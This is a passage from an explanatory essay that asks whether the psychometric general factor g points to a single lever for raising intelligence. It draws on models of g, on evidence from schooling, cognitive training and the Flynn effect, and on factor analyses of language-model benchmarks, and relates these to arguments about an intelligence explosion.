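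If three tests have loadings of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, a treatment that raises *g* by half a standard deviation and does nothing else must raise their scores by 0.45, 0.30 and 0.15 standard deviations. The average gain is 0.30, but two quite different treatments could produce the same average. The table gives the gains from each treatment and, in brackets, each gain divided by the test's loading.

| Loading | Treatment works only through *g* | Treatment raises every score equally | Coaching for one test |
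|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.45 (0.50) | 0.30 (0.33) | 0 (0) |
| 0.6 | 0.30 (0.50) | 0.30 (0.50) | 0 (0) |
| 0.3 | 0.15 (0.50) | 0.30 (1.00) | 0.90 (3.00) |

Only the treatment that works through *g* passes the test. Coaching for one test fails badly, although it raises the average score just as much. The treatment with equal gains also fails, even though it raises all three abilities and is therefore a lever by definition. This is possible because the test detects how a change works, while a lever only has to raise abilities broadly. A treatment that improves many specific skills separately, much as exercise changes many parts of the body, can raise every ability without the gains being larger where the loadings are higher.

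Oxygen is probably a lever of this sort. If thin air lowered scores only through *g*, the pooled results from Ramírez-delaCruz and colleagues would mean that memory tests load about four times as heavily on *g* as reaction-time tests, and attention tests hardly load on it at all. That seems unlikely, although the studies used different people and tests, and the memory estimate is imprecise.

The same condition applies to any variable that is related to the scores only through the factor, including later outcomes. VanderWeele and Vansteelandt tested it on the Satisfaction with Life Scale, a questionnaire with five statements that psychologists had long treated as measuring one underlying factor. An earlier analysis of about 13,000 people had found that higher scores on four of the statements went with a 15 to 28 percent lower risk of dying within four years. The fifth, "If I could live my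 life over, I would change almost nothing", had practically no association with survival. VanderWeele and Vansteelandt calculated that if the questionnaire were related to survival only through the factor, results at least this uneven would occur about once in 90 billion studies. A single factor fitted the correlations between the answers well but could not account for how the answers related to survival.

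A failure does not show whether there are several factors, none, or one that acts alongside other causes. Passing with many different treatments and outcomes would be evidence, though not proof, that the factor is a real cause. VanderWeele and Vansteelandt add that an intervention can alter the factor itself. If a new treatment acts directly on two of the tests and only some people receive it, the correlations will change and so will the loadings. Loadings from before one improvement may then be a poor guide to the next, which matters for any argument about a long series of improvements.

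### Four questions about a proposed lever

Anyone who relies on a lever to argue for an intelligence explosion has to name the lever and answer four questions about it, and showing that a general factor exists doesn't answer any of them.

1. Can anyone change it? Age fails here. If the proposed lever is a bundle, like total cholesterol, its supporters also have to say which part they would change.
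2. Does the change reach most abilities? The evidence has to give the gain on each ability separately, because coaching for one test can raise an average as much as a general improvement does. The gains don't have to be proportional to the loadings.
3. Does it work beyond the range seen so far? Oxygen stops helping once people have enough. Loadings come from a particular group, and they carry no information about a person or machine far above everyone in it. An explosion would soon take machines outside any range that researchers had tested.
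4. Can the system being improved apply it to itself? A mountaineer with a spare oxygen bottle can open the valve, but a clearer head will not refill the bottle. Exercise does better, since people who get fitter can train harder and become fitter still, though each further gain tends to be smaller. In Good's sequence, each machine would have to use the lever on its successor, and the successor would have to be able to do the same.

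## How a general factor can arise without a single cause

A strong general factor can appear in test scores even when thousands of independent causes contribute about equally to them. The British psychologist Godfrey Thomson demonstrated this with dice in 1914, ten years after Spearman's paper. *A Gaggle of Gs* (Tredoux, 2025) recounts the decades-long dispute that followed. Thomson's model and its successors reproduce much the same correlations as a single cause would, but they imply different things about what happens when someone improves one part of a mind, or every part.

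### Thomson's sampling model

Thomson supposed that the mind contains very many small elements, which he called bonds, and that each test draws on a sample of them. He did not specify what the bonds are. Some might be inherited and others learned.

Suppose there are 1,000 elements. People differ in each one independently, with a standard deviation of 1. Each test draws 600 elements at random, and a person's score is the sum of their values on those elements.

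1. A second test also draws 60 percent of the pool, so it will include about 60 percent of the first test's 600 elements. The two tests share about 360.
2. The variances of independent elements add up, so each score has a variance of 600 and a standard deviation of √600, or about 24.5.
3. Only the shared elements make two scores vary together, so the covariance is 360 and the correlation is 360 / 600 = 0.6.
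4. Since every pair of tests correlates at about 0.6, a one-factor model fits, with loadings of √0.6, or about 0.77.

Nothing in this mind resembles a general ability. In a set of ten tests, only about six of the 1,000 elements would contribute to all ten. The factor instead corresponds to a person's total over the whole pool. Each test's correlation with that total is 0.77, exactly its loading, and among people with the same total the tests no longer correlate. So *g* here is a sum, like total cholesterol, and the effect of raising it depends on which elements rise.

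| Change | Tests that improve | Typical gain (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Raise one element by 1 | about 60% | 0.04 |
| Raise 100 random elements by 1 | practically all | 2.4 |
| Raise all 1,000 elements by 0.1 | all | 2.4 |
| Raise all 1,000 elements by 1 | all | 24 |

Improving a single element raises test scores by almost nothing at best, and about 40 percent of tests will not change at all. This is Robin Hanson's picture of a mind with no one place to improve. The last row shows the same mind, with the same general factor, when every element rises by 1. A test then gains 600 points, or about 24 standard deviations (600 / 24.5). The gain is so large because a person's strong and weak elements ordinarily cancel out, and nobody is a full standard deviation above average in all of them. Even raising each element by 0.1, which would be hard to notice in any one of them, would put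 an average person ahead of about 99 percent of people on any test.

A general factor could therefore exist even if no single part were worth improving. Enormous gains could still come from a process that improves every part, as training a neural network may do, but Thomson's model gives no reason to think that such a process exists. The figure of 24 also assumes that the elements keep adding up in the same way far outside the human range.

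A process of this kind would even pass the test of proportional effects. A test that draws on 900 of the 1,000 elements has a loading of √0.9, or 0.95, and one that draws on 300 has a loading of 0.55. Raising every element by 0.1 improves the first by 3.0 standard deviations and the second by 1.73, so each gain is 3.16 times the test's loading. Someone who saw only these results might conclude that the process had worked through a single underlying quantity, when it had improved a thousand elements separately.

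### Shalizi's simulation

In *g, a Statistical Myth*, Shalizi simulated a less tidy version of the model. He used 11 tests, the number in one widely used IQ battery. Each test drew on a random number of abilities from a shared pool of 500, plus a random number of its own. All 2,766 abilities were independent of one another. He generated scores for 1,000 artificial people. A single factor accounted for 48 percent of the variance, with loadings from 0.42 to 0.96, and a standard statistical test showed no need for a second factor.

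That run was unusually favourable. When Shalizi repeated the exercise a thousand times with new draws, the average share was 29 percent, below the usual figure of about 40 percent for people. But the conclusion doesn't depend on the exact share. A researcher who analysed the artificial scores would find the usual signs of a general ability in a population that has none, so these signs can't show that real people have one.

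Shalizi admits that Thomson's model produces scores that fit a single factor too well. Those artificial scores passed a statistical check for one factor, which real test batteries fail because their tests also cluster into domains such as memory and speed.

### Abilities that help one another grow

In Thomson's model, improving one element does nothing for the others. Van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues, in *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* (2006), proposed instead that abilities help one another to grow during childhood, and called this mutualism. A better short-term memory helps a child to develop better strategies, for example, and better strategies make memory more efficient. The equation comes from ecology, where it describes species that benefit one another:

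dxᵢ/dt = aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Kᵢ) + aᵢ Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxⱼxᵢ/Kᵢ

Here xᵢ is the level of ability *i*, and dxᵢ/dt is how fast it is growing. Kᵢ stands for the resources available to that ability, such as the size of the relevant brain system, and aᵢ sets its pace. The first term makes the ability grow quickly and then level off at Kᵢ. The second term adds the help it gets from every other ability *j*, and Mᵢⱼ is the strength of that help. Growth stops when

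xᵢ = Kᵢ + Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxⱼ,

so each ability ends up at the level that its own resources allow, plus the help.

The researchers simulated 1,000 people with 16 abilities each. Resources averaged 3, with a standard deviation of 0.5, and were uncorrelated across abilities. Every M was 0.05. The adult abilities correlated at about 0.5, and a one-factor model fitted well. The researchers also ran a version with no help between abilities, in which the resources correlated at 0.5, as they would if a real *g* lay behind them. The resulting scores looked almost the same as those from the first simulation.

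The equation can also be used to predict the effect of an intervention. With these settings, an average person's abilities all settle at 12, because 3 + 15 × 0.05 × 12 = 12. If a programme raises the resources for one ability by one standard deviation, that ability rises by 0.84 standard deviations, six times the 0.14 gain in each of the other 15. If it raises the resources for all 16 by one standard deviation, every ability rises by 2.9 standard deviations.

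Changing M, the strength of the help, has the largest effect in this model. M is the same for everybody in the simulation, so it cannot explain why one person scores higher than another. Yet raising it by a tenth, from 0.05 to 0.055, would lift the average ability from 12 to about 17, more than seven standard deviations. The effect grows steeply because the total help, 15 × M, acts like the *k* in Yudkowsky's comparison with a nuclear pile. When the total reaches 1, the abilities never stop growing. Van der Maas and colleagues exclude such values as unrealistic for people. Nobody has measured the real values of M, so these figures only illustrate how the model behaves.

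In the model, the ability with the highest loading is also not necessarily the best one to improve first. In one simulation, a single ability strongly helped all the others, and in another, the others strongly helped it. It had the highest loading both times, but improving it would do much for the other abilities only in the first case. Van der Maas and colleagues therefore warn that training working memory may not raise general intelligence, even though the two correlate highly. They add that the best place to intervene in a complex system may not be the original cause of the problem. For example, fertiliser is the most likely cause of murky lakes, but removing most of the fish sometimes clears the water better than cutting the fertiliser does.

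### Shared bottlenecks

Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway proposed process overlap theory in 2016. They keep Thomson's idea that tests draw on overlapping samples of mental elements, but they identify many of those elements. Some processes serve only one kind of content, such as words or shapes. Others are executive processes, which control attention in many kinds of task by, for example, keeping a goal in mind, ignoring distractions and suppressing an obvious but wrong response. No single process contributes to every test item, so there is no general ability. In *What Is IQ?*, Kovacs and Conway therefore redefine IQ as something that emerges from specific abilities.

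*Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence*, which both men co-wrote, gives the theory as an equation. In simplified form, for an item that makes executive and spatial demands,

P(correct) = P(meeting the executive demands) × P(meeting the spatial demands).

Each probability on the right depends on how the sum of a person's levels on the relevant processes compares with the item's difficulty. A strong process can therefore make up for a weak one in the same domain, but not for one in another domain, because the probabilities are multiplied.

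Suppose someone has a 50 percent chance of meeting the executive demands of a verbal, a spatial and a numerical item, and a 90 percent chance of meeting the specific demands of each. They will solve each item 45 percent of the time. Perfect spatial processes would raise their success on the spatial item to 50 percent and do nothing for the other two. Raising the executive chance to 90 percent would raise success on all three items to 81 percent. Further executive improvement could add at most 9 percentage points, because the specific demands cap success at 90 percent.

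Of these models, process overlap theory comes closest to identifying a possible lever in people. That lever would be a small group of processes, though, and improving them would soon stop producing gains, just as Hanson's sedated patients stop improving once they are awake.

Psychologists disagree about whether process overlap theory explains *g* or only renames it. In *Getting Spearman off the Skyhook* (2016), Deary, Cox and Ritchie object that researchers infer executive processes from tests very like the ones that yield *g*, and that executive processes and *g* turn out to be almost identical statistically. Burgoyne et al. (2022) reanalysed existing data and found that control of attention and *g* are closely related. That finding is consistent with process overlap theory, but equally consistent with control of attention being one broad ability. Kovacs and Conway concede that their original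 account did not explain how the executive system works.

### The case for a real common cause

The blog post *Is Psychometric g a Myth?* convincingly rebuts one of Shalizi's important arguments, that tests correlate because psychologists design them to. It describes a series of test batteries whose designers rejected *g* or set out to measure separate abilities, and a general factor appeared in all of them. In one study, twins and their relatives took three batteries with 42 tests altogether. All 861 correlations between the tests were positive, and the general factors of the three batteries were statistically indistinguishable.

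This shows that the correlations are a fact about people, but not what causes them. The post accepts that Thomson's model fits the correlations as well as a single cause does. Under that model, different batteries can still yield the same factor if all the tests draw on the same pool, although the post argues that the factors would differ. In the example with 1,000 elements, any large battery will measure the same total.

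Arthur Jensen, the leading modern defender of *g*, raised more serious objections in his 1998 book *The g Factor*, which the post quotes. Repeating digits forwards and repeating them backwards surely use many of the same elements, yet scores on those two tasks correlate less than scores on vocabulary and arranging coloured blocks. Brain damage is an even bigger problem. If an injury destroyed all 600 elements behind one test in the example, every other test would lose about 360 of its own. But some patients lose one ability almost completely and keep another that correlates highly with it in the general population.

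Jensen instead compared abilities to two electric motors that run off one battery. As the battery runs down, both motors slow, although they have no parts in common, and breaking one leaves the other unharmed. This would explain the patients better than Thomson's shared elements do. Mutualism can explain them too, because two abilities that helped each other grow in childhood need not depend on each other in adulthood.

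Some of the genetic evidence also favours a common cause. Defenders often cite the heritability of *g*, but Shalizi correctly replies that any weighted sum of heritable abilities will be heritable. However, *Is Psychometric g a Myth?* quotes a 2004 review by Plomin and Spinath that put the genetic correlations between different abilities close to 1, which would mean that largely the same genetic differences affect all of them. If each of the 1,000 elements had its own genes, the genetic correlation between two tests would be only 0.6, the same as their overlap. Mutualism also has some trouble explaining why tests with higher loadings tend to be more heritable. Van der Maas and colleagues have to assume that the genetic influences on different resources correlate slightly, at between 0.01 and 0.09, which they admit goes against the idea of their model.

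If the same genes affect many abilities, they may do so by changing some property of the whole brain. A comment on *Contra Alexander on the Bitter Lesson and IQ*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that this property is the design of the neurons. The commenter argues that each brain uses basically one neuron design throughout, but that the design varies from person to person. Neuron design could then be a common cause of variation, since a person with better neurons would have them everywhere. The commenter adds that *g* correlates even with reaction speed and accuracy with firearms, which would be more surprising if different brain regions used different kinds of neuron. The post itself attributes the human *g* to an architecture that nearly everyone shares, with working vision, memory and language, but a shared architecture cannot explain why the people who have it differ.

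Brain-wide properties probably explain part of *g*, and brain scans offer some support for this. People whose white matter, the wiring that connects brain regions, is healthy in one place tend to have healthy white matter elsewhere. According to Deary and colleagues, this shared white matter health accounts for about 10 percent of the variance in *g*. Adding other brain measures brings the figure to about 20 percent, at least in older people. Researchers have yet to account for the rest.

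A common cause could also lie outside the brain. Shalizi imagines three abilities that depend on separate brain regions and separate genes, and supposes that people can train each one without affecting the others. Nutrition, disease and stress might still affect all three, and the general factor would then measure the quality of a child's environment. That environment would be a lever because people can change it, but improving it would mean changing several different things.

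### Where the dispute stands

Some psychologists doubt that Thomson and Spearman really disagreed. Deary and colleagues endorse Cyril Burt's 1940 argument that a brain made of a huge number of identical nerve cells would have a single general factor, just as a bushel of wheat is still a bushel when described as innumerable grains. They think that neither statistics nor biology can yet decide between the two theories. *Is Psychometric g a Myth?* also calls the choice between them, in many ways, a distinction without a difference, and compares *g* to height, which is a sum of the lengths of many bones.

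This is fair for predicting how people will do at school or work, but the difference is essential to the question of levers. We can't tell from the fact that height is a sum of bone lengths whether anything can lengthen all the bones together. Growth hormone can do so in children, but doctors had to discover this by studying growth and couldn't have learned it from bone lengths alone.

Tredoux sharpens Burt's argument. He argues that because any element in Thomson's model may contribute to any test, each element is already a small piece of general ability, so the model assumes what it is supposed to explain. Tredoux is right that the correlations depend on tests sharing elements. If every element served only one test, the tests would not correlate. But an element can be useful for many tests and still contribute very little to each, like the one that adds 0.04 standard deviations, so his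 argument doesn't show that there is a single lever.

Sarraf, Woodley of Menie and colleagues (2026), in *More than "just 1 g"?*, try to combine the two sides. They set out to explain why fluid ability, which is skill at solving unfamiliar problems, is almost indistinguishable from *g* among broad domains, while tests of acquired knowledge, such as vocabulary, have the highest *g* loadings among individual tests. They conclude that there are two general factors. One is a real cause and is associated mainly with fluid ability, while the other only summarises many separate influences and is associated mainly with knowledge. If they are right, only the first might be something a person could raise directly.

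This is one of several positions, and the second factor was weak in the four genetic datasets they combined. Like most evidence in this dispute, theirs comes from comparing people rather than deliberately improving anyone's abilities.

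## What happens when people's abilities are deliberately raised

Researchers have measured how schooling, brain training and public-health campaigns affect a wide range of abilities. Their results are better evidence about whether a single lever exists than correlations between people are. Schooling improves many abilities at once, while practising a single skill improves little else. The clearest cases of one cause affecting many abilities are deficiencies and poisons.

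### Schooling

People who spend longer in education score higher on intelligence tests, partly because people who already score high stay in education longer. *Education and Cognitive Functioning Across the Life Span* describes a meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of many others) in which intelligence measured between the ages of 3 and 10 correlated 0.42 with how much education people later completed. Researchers have to separate the effect of schooling from these earlier differences in ability to find out whether schooling raises ability.

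*How much does education improve intelligence?* (Ritchie and Tucker-Drob, 2018) pooled 142 estimates from 42 datasets covering 615,812 people. The studies used three methods, and all three showed a benefit from education. The table gives the benefit in IQ points, which have an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15.

| Whom the researchers compared | Gain per extra year of education |
|---|---|
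| People with more and less education, adjusting for their scores on an earlier test | 1.20 |
| People whom a new law kept in school for longer, and people whom it did not affect | 2.06 |
| Children born just before and just after the cutoff date for starting school | 5.23 |

In the 1960s Norway raised compulsory schooling from seven years to nine, but districts made the change at different times, for reasons that had little to do with pupils' abilities. Researchers could therefore compare similar boys who had to stay in school for different lengths of time. Each extra year raised their IQ scores at entry to military service by about 3.7 points.

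The studies of new laws are probably the most trustworthy of the three kinds. The cutoff studies give the largest gains, but they test children soon after the lessons, and Ritchie and Tucker-Drob found none that checked whether the gains lasted into adulthood. Their gains were also larger on tests of material that schools teach directly (6.2 points) than on other tests (3.8 points). Studies that adjust for an earlier test can mistake errors in that test for an effect of education. If the early test underestimates a bright child, that child will probably stay in education longer and also do better on the later test. *A formal model accounting for measurement reliability shows attenuated effect* finds that the apparent benefit of higher education shrinks once researchers allow for this error.

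The gains from schooling are broad. In the studies of new laws, an extra year added 2.3 points on tests of reasoning, memory and speed and 1.0 on tests of knowledge, though the gap between those two gains could easily be due to chance. An Israeli study of more than 12,000 children found that schooling improved scores on all twelve of its tests. *Schooling substantially improves intelligence* (Judd, Sauce and Klingberg, 2022) found that schooling improved working memory, reasoning and knowledge in 6,567 children aged 9 to 11. *Education Is Positively and Causally Linked With Spatial Navigation Ability* reports a benefit for navigating in a video game, a skill few schools teach. The benefit also seems to last. In the studies of new laws, it was no smaller in people tested at about 70 than in those tested at 18.

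Schooling is therefore a lever. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob could not determine whether it works by raising *g*, however, because almost all the studies they analyzed reported scores on particular tests and did not estimate *g*.

*Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability* (Ritchie, Bates and Deary, 2015) examined whether schooling raises *g* or only performance on particular tests. The researchers studied 1,091 people, most of whom had taken an intelligence test as Scottish schoolchildren in 1947, at age 11, and all of whom took ten varied tests at about 70. If schooling had worked only through *g*, it should have raised the ten scores in proportion to their loadings on *g*, which is the test of proportional effects. The researchers compared three models, all of which allowed for intelligence at 11. In the first, schooling raised *g*, which raised the scores. In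 the second, schooling also raised some scores directly. In the third, schooling affected only individual test scores and not *g*. The third model fitted best. If schooling had worked only through *g*, results at least this uneven would have come up by chance in fewer than one study in 1,000.

In the best model, schooling improved seven of the ten scores. Each year of school raised them by the equivalent of roughly 0.8 to 2 IQ points, with the largest gain on a test of remembering stories. Schooling had no detectable effect on the other three tests, which all measured working memory.

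This is only one study, and the researchers did not control who got more schooling. They had only one childhood test to adjust for, and almost sixty years passed between the two rounds of testing. All three models also fitted the data well, so the choice between them depends on fairly small differences in fit. Ritchie and colleagues accept that schooling might have general effects that fade with age, and the improvement in working memory that Judd and colleagues found in children is compatible with this. Still, the Scottish evidence favours the view that schooling, like exercise, improves many things separately.

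It is also unclear how far education can raise intelligence. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob suspected that each additional year adds less than the one before, but they knew of no rigorous study that had tested this.

### Training working memory

Psychologists have also tried to raise intelligence by training working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it. Working memory correlates highly with fluid ability, also called fluid intelligence. If it were a bottleneck for reasoning, a few weeks of practice might improve reasoning in general. In the *n*-back task, which a typical programme uses, a computer shows a series of letters or squares, and the trainee responds whenever the current one matches the one shown *n* steps earlier. The computer increases *n* as the trainee improves. In an early study, Jaeggi and others reported that healthy young adults became more intelligent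 after this kind of training, and companies now sell similar programmes.

Later experiments mostly failed to confirm this. *Can we enhance working memory?* (Rodas, Asimakopoulou and Greene, 2024) pooled experiments on healthy adults, who trained for about 20 sessions on average. The gains below are in standard deviations, relative to people who did not have the training.

| Tests taken after the training | Comparisons | Participants | Gain |
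|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks very similar to the trained ones | 18 | 1,521 | 1.14 |
| Other working-memory tasks | 52 | 3,737 | 0.18 |
| Fluid intelligence | 33 | 2,729 | 0.007 |

A gain of 1.14 would put an average trainee ahead of about 87 percent of untrained people. A gain of 0.18 would put them ahead of about 57 percent, and a gain of 0.007 is practically nothing. *Working Memory Training Does Not Improve Performance on Measures of Intelligence*, an earlier meta-analysis of 87 publications, found a similar pattern.

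These figures show that the programmes do not raise intelligence, but they are weaker evidence about whether improving working memory would, because the programmes hardly improved it. If raising someone's working memory by one standard deviation raised their fluid intelligence by half of one, a gain of 0.18 in working memory would produce a gain of 0.09 in fluid intelligence. The margin of error on the pooled result runs from −0.105 to 0.118, so an effect of that size could exist undetected. Rodas and colleagues similarly write that a noticeable change in fluid intelligence may require a relatively large change in working memory. However, they found no sign that the experiments with larger gains in working memory also had larger gains in fluid intelligence.

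Other kinds of training have done no better. Gobet and Sala (2022), in *Cognitive Training*, report an analysis of 14 meta-analyses, with 21,968 participants, covering working-memory training, video games, music lessons, chess and games that involve physical exercise. On tasks only loosely related to the training, the average gain was 0.12 standard deviations. It fell to zero when they corrected for journals' tendency to publish positive results and counted only experiments in which the comparison group also did an engaging activity, which guards against people doing better merely because they expect to. Gobet and Sala found hardly any real variation between studies, which suggests that the zero average does not conceal a mix of programmes that work and programmes that do harm. They conclude that far transfer, meaning improvement on tasks unlike the trained ones, does not exist.

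That is too strong as a general statement about learning, since schooling improves many abilities. The difference may be the amount and variety of practice. Brain-training experiments often involve only about ten hours on a few similar tasks. BPS's *Working memory training won't make you more intelligent* describes education as broad brain training for several hours a day, most weeks of the year, over many years. If each kind of practice improves mainly the skills closest to it, a curriculum with enough different kinds will still improve most abilities. Robin Hanson would expect this if the mind has no single part that could be improved to raise every ability.

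It is unclear whether computerised training helps older people with mild cognitive impairment, who might have more to gain because their abilities have declined. *Cognitive transfer and durability of computerised cognitive training in older adults* pools six trials with 376 such people. Even on tasks close to the trained ones, the average gain was only 0.14 standard deviations, with a margin of error from −0.23 to 0.50 that includes both harm and benefit.

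### Taking the same test again

The quickest way to raise an IQ score is to take the test again. *Automatic- and Transformer-Based Automatic Item Generation* reports a usual gain of about 0.4 standard deviations, or 6 IQ points, when people retake the identical test, and about 0.22 standard deviations when they take a different version. If the new questions differ from the old ones only superficially, the gain is often almost as large as with the identical test.

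Few people believe that practising a test for an afternoon makes someone 6 points more intelligent, and the pattern of gains gives a reason to doubt it. If the gains came only through *g*, the gain on each part of a test would correlate perfectly, at 1, with that part's *g* loading. According to Armstrong and Woodley (2013), retest gains are largest on the parts with the lowest loadings. *What does it take to show IQ gains?*, a forum post, quotes a 2007 paper by te Nijenhuis and others on earlier studies. One of these studies found correlations between −0.11 and −0.86. Another found −0.08 for practice and −0.87 for coaching. These correlations are imprecise because a test battery has only a few parts, but all of them are far from 1.

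Retaking an intelligence test raises people's total scores because they become familiar with the questions and pick up tricks for answering them. The benefit extends little beyond similar tests, so retesting is not a lever for improving abilities in general.

### The Flynn effect

Average IQ scores also rose in many countries during the twentieth century. Psychologists call this the Flynn effect, after James Flynn, who brought it to wide attention. In Cato Unbound's *Shattering Intelligence* (2007), Flynn reports that American children gained almost 18 points between 1947 and 2002 on a standard IQ test, the Wechsler Intelligence Scale for Children. Flynn's figures for particular tests over those years are very uneven:

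| Test | Gain (IQ points) |
|---|---|
| Raven's Matrices (completing patterns of shapes) | about 27.5 |
| Similarities (saying what two things have in common) | 24 |
| Arithmetic | 4 |
| Information (general knowledge) | 2 |

Generational gains in IQ scores tend to be smaller on tests with higher g loadings. *Is the Flynn effect on g?* (te Nijenhuis and van der Flier, 2013), a meta-analysis with data on 16,663 people, reports a correlation of −0.38 between gains and loadings.

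Flynn argued that abilities that go together at any given time can still change separately over the years. A person who is good at arithmetic will probably be good at Raven's Matrices too, yet over 55 years children improved enormously at the matrices and barely at arithmetic. He attributed this to societies coming to value some skills more than others. Modern life has taught children to classify things as scientists do, but it has not taught them more facts. A child asked today what dogs and rabbits have in common is likely to say that both are mammals, whereas an earlier child might have said that people use dogs to hunt rabbits.

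According to Flynn, American schools had been teaching children to solve matrix problems since 1990, on the theory that this would improve their mathematics because the two skills are correlated. He thought the schools had wasted time because they drew the wrong conclusion from *g*.

The psychologist Linda Gottfredson replied in Cato Unbound's *Shattering Logic to Explain the Flynn Effect* that Flynn had confused averages with correlations. Tall people tend to be heavier, and if everybody gained ten pounds, the correlation between height and weight would not change. Similarly, the average score on one test can rise while the average on another stays the same, without changing the correlation between them. The general factor depends only on the correlations, so uneven gains cannot "shatter" it. Gottfredson added that there was no evidence that *g* itself had risen. If it had, she would expect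 the largest gains on the tests with the highest *g* loadings, and those tests do not show them.

Gottfredson is right that the Flynn effect leaves *g* intact as a description of how people differ. But her example is also a good reason not to treat *g* as evidence of a lever. If two tests can stay highly correlated while only one of them improves, a teacher can't infer from a high correlation whether improving one will improve the other. Flynn and Gottfredson disagree about whether the gains amount to greater intelligence, but neither attributes them to an increase in a single general ability.

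Flynn went too far when he said that the figures clearly rule out any functional relationship between matrices and arithmetic. The change was not an experiment, and much besides reasoning changed in American life over those 55 years. Better reasoning might have helped children with arithmetic while something else, such as less drill in class, held their scores down. His data do show that the two skills can rise at very different rates, which is enough to make *g* a poor guide for a school deciding what to teach.

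The cause of the Flynn effect is still disputed. Gottfredson noted that people in many countries also grew taller as their scores rose, which she took as evidence against a purely cultural explanation. If better nutrition or health contributed, part of the effect came from changes to the whole body, including the brain.

### Iodine and lead

Iodine deficiency is the clearest case of one physical cause that affects many abilities. The body needs iodine to make thyroid hormone, which a fetus needs for normal brain development. If a pregnant woman has far too little iodine, her child may grow up with a severe intellectual disability, often with deafness and difficulty moving. Governments can prevent this very cheaply by having manufacturers add iodine to salt. Lead, in any amount, damages children's developing brains and affects their attention, language and reasoning. Governments reduced the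 exposure of whole populations by banning leaded petrol.

Flynn himself accepted that some influences reach the whole brain. He mentioned blood supply, the chemical messenger dopamine and the body's response to stress, and thought they may well be why a general factor appears when psychologists compare people.

Like oxygen, iodine adds to the general factor only where people differ in how much they have. In a region where some mothers have enough and others do not, the shortage will strengthen the correlations between their children's scores on different tests. Once iodised salt reaches every family, that contribution disappears, although children's brains still need iodine just as much.

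Both cases resemble Hanson's sedated patients, because removing the handicap brings people up to normal and then stops helping. Extra iodine does not help a child who already has enough, and too much can disturb the thyroid. The damage is harder to reverse than sedation, so these interventions are powerful but have to come early. Iodine given in childhood does not fully undo harm done before birth, and drugs that clear lead from a child's blood have not reliably restored lost abilities.

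### What experiments on people leave out

No known intervention takes healthy, well-educated adults far above the normal range in most of their abilities. This does not show that minds in general have no powerful lever, because researchers have tried only a small part of what could in principle be changed. They can alter what people practise, eat and breathe, but they cannot double the number of nerve cells in a person's brain, change the rule by which the connections between those cells strengthen, or return the person to infancy to learn everything again with a better brain.

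Some of the most promising candidates for a single lever cannot be changed in people. In the mutualism model, by far the most effective change was to increase how much abilities help one another, and no teacher or doctor knows how to do that. If the design of a person's neurons affects every ability, as the LessWrong commenter suggested, that cannot be changed in a living adult either. Evolution was also limited in how far it could push such things, because a larger brain needs more energy and makes birth more dangerous, but those limits do not apply to a computer program.

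An AI developer can run the experiment that psychologists cannot. The developer can build two neural networks that differ only in size, train both from scratch on the same text, and give both the same tests. Any systematic difference in the scores is then an effect of size. The developer can test the amount of text, its quality or the learning rule in the same way, and can repeat the comparison as often as the budget allows.

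Changing one part of an AI system may not improve everything the system does. A new learning rule might improve a network's mathematics and nothing else, just as *n*-back training improves performance on the *n*-back task. A model can also do better on a test because its training included similar questions, which is the same problem that makes people's retest scores misleading. For both models and people, evidence of a general improvement has to come from tasks very different from the ones in training.

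## General factors in language models and what produces them

Most evidence for a general factor in AI comes from applying methods descended from Spearman's to published benchmark scores, not from experiments. In recent analyses, a single factor typically accounts for two thirds or more of the differences between models, compared with about 40 percent in people. Much of the factor's apparent strength comes from the models and benchmarks that researchers happen to have, so it is weaker evidence for a single underlying quantity than it looks.

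### From three factors to one

In an early analysis, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) compared 29 language models on 27 tasks and identified three factors, which they called reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling (predicting text). These factors overlapped considerably. According to Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, comprehension correlated 0.51 with reasoning and 0.43 with language modelling, and pairs of tasks correlated 0.56 on average. The statistical model fitted the data poorly, which Burnell and his co-authors had expected with so few language models.

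In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac (2024) downloaded scores for 3,862 models from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and removed near-duplicates until 591 remained. They expected to find four narrower factors modelled on human abilities, such as reasoning and quantitative knowledge, but that structure did not fit the data. They settled on one strong general factor and a weaker one for knowledge and reading.

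Later researchers have mostly found a dominant factor too. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) analysed 156 models on ten benchmarks, including graduate-level science, programming and competition mathematics. The loadings ranged from 0.77 to 0.94, almost the same range as for Spearman's four school subjects. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) collected scores for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025, though only 19 had results on all five main benchmarks. Kearns studied 4,395 models on 19 kinds of puzzle, all from one benchmark, BIG-Bench Hard. *AGC-Bench* (Beaty, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) looked for a general factor in creativity by running 83 models on 67 sets of creative tasks and averaging the results into six domains, including humour, storytelling and science.

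| Analysis | Models | Tests | Method | Share of the leading factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | Factor analysis (three factors) | 33% of the shared variance |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | Factor analysis | 66% |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | Factor analysis (five factors) | 72% of the shared variance |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | Principal components | 90% |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | Factor analysis | 75% |
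| Beaty and colleagues | 83 | 6 domain averages | Factor analysis, with the share taken from the leading component | 81.5% |

These percentages are not directly comparable. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) explains that a principal component includes noise specific to each benchmark as well as what the benchmarks share, while factor analysis counts only the shared part. If every pair among five tests correlates 0.5, the factor accounts for 50 percent of the variance and the leading component for 60 percent. The figures from Krakauer and from Beaty and colleagues are therefore somewhat high. Averaging raises the creativity figure further, because each score combines about eleven tasks, whose peculiarities largely cancel out. Kearns's 72 percent excludes the variance specific to each puzzle, so the factor's share of the total variance is lower.

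Test scores correlate more strongly across language models than across people, partly because of measurement error. In Ilić and Gignac's data, two tests correlated 0.73 on average across models, while two tests usually correlate 0.45 to 0.50 across people. Fatigue doesn't affect a model's scores, and a model can answer thousands of questions, so its scores contain very little error. If human tests have a reliability of 0.80, which is close to Ilić and Gignac's estimate for tests in practice, Spearman's correction raises a correlation from 0.48 to 0.60, still below the 0.73 for models.

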